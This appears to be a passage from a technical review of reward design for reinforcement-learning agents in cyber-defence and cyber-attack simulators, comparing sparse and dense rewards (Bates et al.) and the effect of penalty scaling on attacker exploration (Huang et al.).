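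If NASim rewarded the agent on every turn, ending the episode at the goal would stop the rewards, so the agent might put off the last target for as long as it could. CybORG avoids this problem because its episodes have a fixed length, set at 30, 50 or 100 turns for the competition in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). *CyGym* (2025) uses a similar reward rule, summing the attacker's reward over compromised devices according to each one's current state and adding a reward for discovering new devices.

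The CAGE attackers that Foley and colleagues studied follow fixed rules, so they don't learn from any of these rewards. Both aim for the operational server, but their routes differ because only one has the network's layout. That one heads for the server, while the other works its way through the subnets.

### Sparse and dense rewards for defenders

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) made the most thorough comparison of rewards in this field in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, which studies agents that defend a network. They compared sparse rewards, which depend on only one or two outcomes, with dense rewards, which depend on many events. They trained agents 25 times for each setting and tested every trained agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 turns.

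Bates and colleagues mainly used Yawning Titan, a simulator that reduces a network to nodes and the links between them. They arranged between 2 and 50 nodes in a line, with the attacker entering at a fixed point. The attacker tried to take as many nodes as possible. It attacked on 90% of turns, and its attacks always succeeded. The defender could scan the network or restore a node, and in an extended version could also place a decoy.

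They then repeated the comparison in MiniCAGE, a faster version of the second CAGE challenge. It has 13 hosts in three subnets, and the attacker takes the shortest route to the operational server. They used PPO and deep Q-learning (DQN) in both simulators.

Agents trained on different rewards can't be compared by their returns, so Bates and colleagues scored them by the number of nodes the attacker held. They counted in the middle and at the end of each turn and kept the higher number. A count at the end alone would miss a node that the attacker took and the defender cleaned within the same turn. The table gives the average score for each reward, and lower is better. The Yawning Titan figures are for the version with decoys.

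| Reward | What the defender earns per turn in Yawning Titan | Yawning Titan, PPO | Yawning Titan, DQN | MiniCAGE, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if the attacker holds no node | 2.69 | 1.48 | 1.29 |
| Sparse negative | −1 if the attacker holds every node | 10.29 | 5.98 | 2.77 |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | 2.00 | 1.12 | 1.35 |
| Dense negative | −1 for each node the attacker holds | 6.29 | 3.80 | Not tested |
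| Complex dense | The same, plus penalties for the defender's own actions | 6.21 | 5.44 | 1.41 |

MiniCAGE used the standard CAGE reward as its complex dense reward. Its sparse positive reward also required the attacker to be in the user subnet, and its sparse negative reward penalized disruption of the operational server.

The advantage of the two rewards with a positive part was largest in big networks. In the 50-node network, when the attacker moved first on each turn, all 25 PPO agents trained on either of these rewards found the best possible policy. They restored a node every turn, which limited the attacker to an average of 0.9 nodes. No agent trained on dense rewards found this policy, and the attacker held 10 to 13 nodes on average. When the order of moves was random, agents did much worse with every reward. The attacker's average in the 50-node network rose to 18 nodes for sparse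 positive-negative, 27 for sparse positive and more than 31 for the others.

The pattern has exceptions. With DQN and the defender moving first, the dense negative reward gave the best average, 0.77 nodes, compared with 1.25 and 2.12 for the two successful sparse rewards. In MiniCAGE, the differences among the three best rewards were small.

Bates and colleagues also report that training was much steadier with sparse rewards. Their measure of fluctuation over time was more than 20 times as high with dense rewards. Part of this gap may be due to scale, because the measure appears to be in units of reward and dense rewards add up to much larger totals. On their normalized measure of variation between training runs, the sparse positive and dense negative rewards tied.

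All the rewards that did badly consisted only of penalties, so Bates and colleagues used a ten-node network to test whether the sign of the reward explained the result. They subtracted 1 from the sparse positive reward, so that the defender received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise, and agents trained on it still did about as well. They also replaced the dense penalty with a reward of 1 for every node the attacker did not hold, and agents trained on it did about as badly as before. Scoring the defender node by node caused the poor results, whatever the sign of the reward.

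### Which behavior was riskier?

The average number of compromised hosts says little about which ones the attacker reached. In MiniCAGE, Bates and colleagues counted how often per episode the attacker gained privileged access to each kind of machine and how often it disrupted the operational server:

| Events per episode | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Standard CAGE reward |
|---|---|---|---|
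| Privileged access to user machines | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Privileged access to enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Privileged access to the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |

Bates and colleagues consider the sparse positive policy better aligned with network security because it keeps the attacker among the user machines, which have the fewest privileges. It also restored machines less often, 66 times per episode compared with 86, even though it was not penalized for restoring them.

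The counts of privileged access probably exaggerate the difference, because an attacker that loses a server has to break in again, and each break-in is counted. Agents trained on the standard reward restored enterprise hosts 57 times per episode, which would have produced many repeat break-ins. The average number of hosts the attacker controlled differed much less, at 1.29 compared with 1.41.

Agents trained on the dense reward were better at avoiding disruption, the worst outcome. They allowed about one disruption in 33 episodes, while those trained on the sparse positive reward allowed more than one in four. Their worst 5% of results were also better, with about two compromised hosts per turn instead of three. The standard dense reward penalizes disruption ten times as heavily as a compromised server, and its agents learned to prevent disruption above all. An operator who cares mainly about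 keeping the factory running might prefer them.

Bates and colleagues trace the difference in behavior to the sizes of the penalties. Restoring a machine subtracts 1, the same as leaving a user machine in the attacker's hands for ten turns. Counting only these two penalties, a defender gains from restoring a user machine only if this keeps the attacker off it for more than ten turns. Agents trained on the standard reward made 16 of their 86 restorations on user machines, compared with 63 of 66 for agents trained on the sparse positive reward. The attacker has to pass through the user machines to reach the servers, so a penalty that looks sensible for one machine can weaken the defense of the whole network.

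### What carries over to attackers

An attacker's reward also sets the relative value of different events. If the reward is 10 for an ordinary host and 100 for a sensitive one, ten ordinary hosts are worth as much as one sensitive host, whether or not the designer intended this. The MiniCAGE results show that trained agents can respond to such ratios in ways the designer may not want.

The finding that sparse rewards train better agents does not carry over easily to attackers. A defender starts with a clean network, so it can earn a reward from the first turn for keeping it clean. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first, defenders trained on the sparse positive reward earned an average of 100 points in 100 turns. Their reward was sparse only in that it depended on a single condition. An attacker starts far from its goal and may never receive a reward for reaching it. Bates and colleagues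 acknowledge that sparse rewards worked partly because the agents started in or near the goal state, and they don't claim that such rewards are better everywhere.

The sparse negative reward shows how poorly agents can learn when feedback is rare, but the defender's feedback is rare for a different reason than that of an attacker rewarded for winning. As the defender improves, it gets less feedback because the attacker takes the whole network less often. The attacker's difficulty is getting its first few wins, since its feedback becomes more frequent as it improves.

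These experiments also did not test whether payments lead agents to pursue hosts outside the goal, because the defender's goal included every node under all five rewards. The dense negative reward, which subtracts 1 for each node the attacker holds, is almost the same as Bates and colleagues' evaluation score. An agent that maximized this reward would have scored well, so the poor results point to a failure of learning. By contrast, a per-host payment above break-even would lead even an agent that learns perfectly to take unneeded hosts.

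Both effects could occur in the same experiment. In theory, adding a constant to the reward in Yawning Titan's fixed-length episodes doesn't change the best policy, but Bates and colleagues found that it initially had a large effect on PPO. The standard software limits the combined size of the updates to the agent's policy and to its estimate of future rewards. When that estimate was far off, correcting it used up most of the limit, leaving little for the policy. The effect largely disappeared after they separated the two updates and adjusted some settings. Attackers trained on a sensitive-host reward and a per-host reward could differ for a similar reason, because the two rewards add up to different totals.

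### One study that counted an attacker's hosts

Huang, Cody and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Surveillance Detection Routes via Reinforcement Learning, Attack Graphs, and Cyber Terrain*, come closest to the comparison missing from NASim. They varied an attacker's reward and reported how many hosts the attacker explored. The attacker had to learn which services run on a target host while avoiding the network's defenses. It earned 100 for doing so and 1 for each service it discovered on any host. Scans and exploits carried penalties of 1 to 6, depending on the kinds of service a host ran, because some services suggest stronger defenses.

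Huang and colleagues then raised all the penalties by a scale factor and ran the attack against three different targets:

| Penalty scale | Hosts explored, target (3, 1) | Hosts explored, target (8, 2) | Hosts explored, target (9, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 11 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The number of services discovered also fell, from 207 to 72 for the first target and to 104 for the others, as the break-even calculation predicts. If the scale multiplies the penalties, scanning a host of the least protected kind subtracts 1 at the lowest setting and 11 at the highest. The scan must then reveal at least two services to yield a net gain at the lowest setting, and at least twelve at the highest. Huang and colleagues say that the attacks at the lowest setting explore several networks unnecessarily and leave a larger trace in the defenders' logs.

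However, the goal changed along with the penalties. In a warm-up phase before training, the algorithm looked for hosts where a scan brought a positive reward. It added the most rewarding one in each subnet to the goal and set its reward to 100. With higher penalties, fewer hosts qualified, so the attacker had to visit fewer hosts. Some of the six hosts at the lowest setting were therefore probably on-path for the enlarged goal, even if the original target didn't require them.

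The counts are also uncertain. Huang and colleagues give one number for each setting, with no range across training runs. For target (3, 1) at a scale of 3, they write in their discussion that the agent took control of two heavily penalized hosts when it needed only one, but their results table lists one. Repeating the experiment without the warm-up phase, and with the original target as the only goal, would show how much of the drop from six hosts to two or three came from the penalties.
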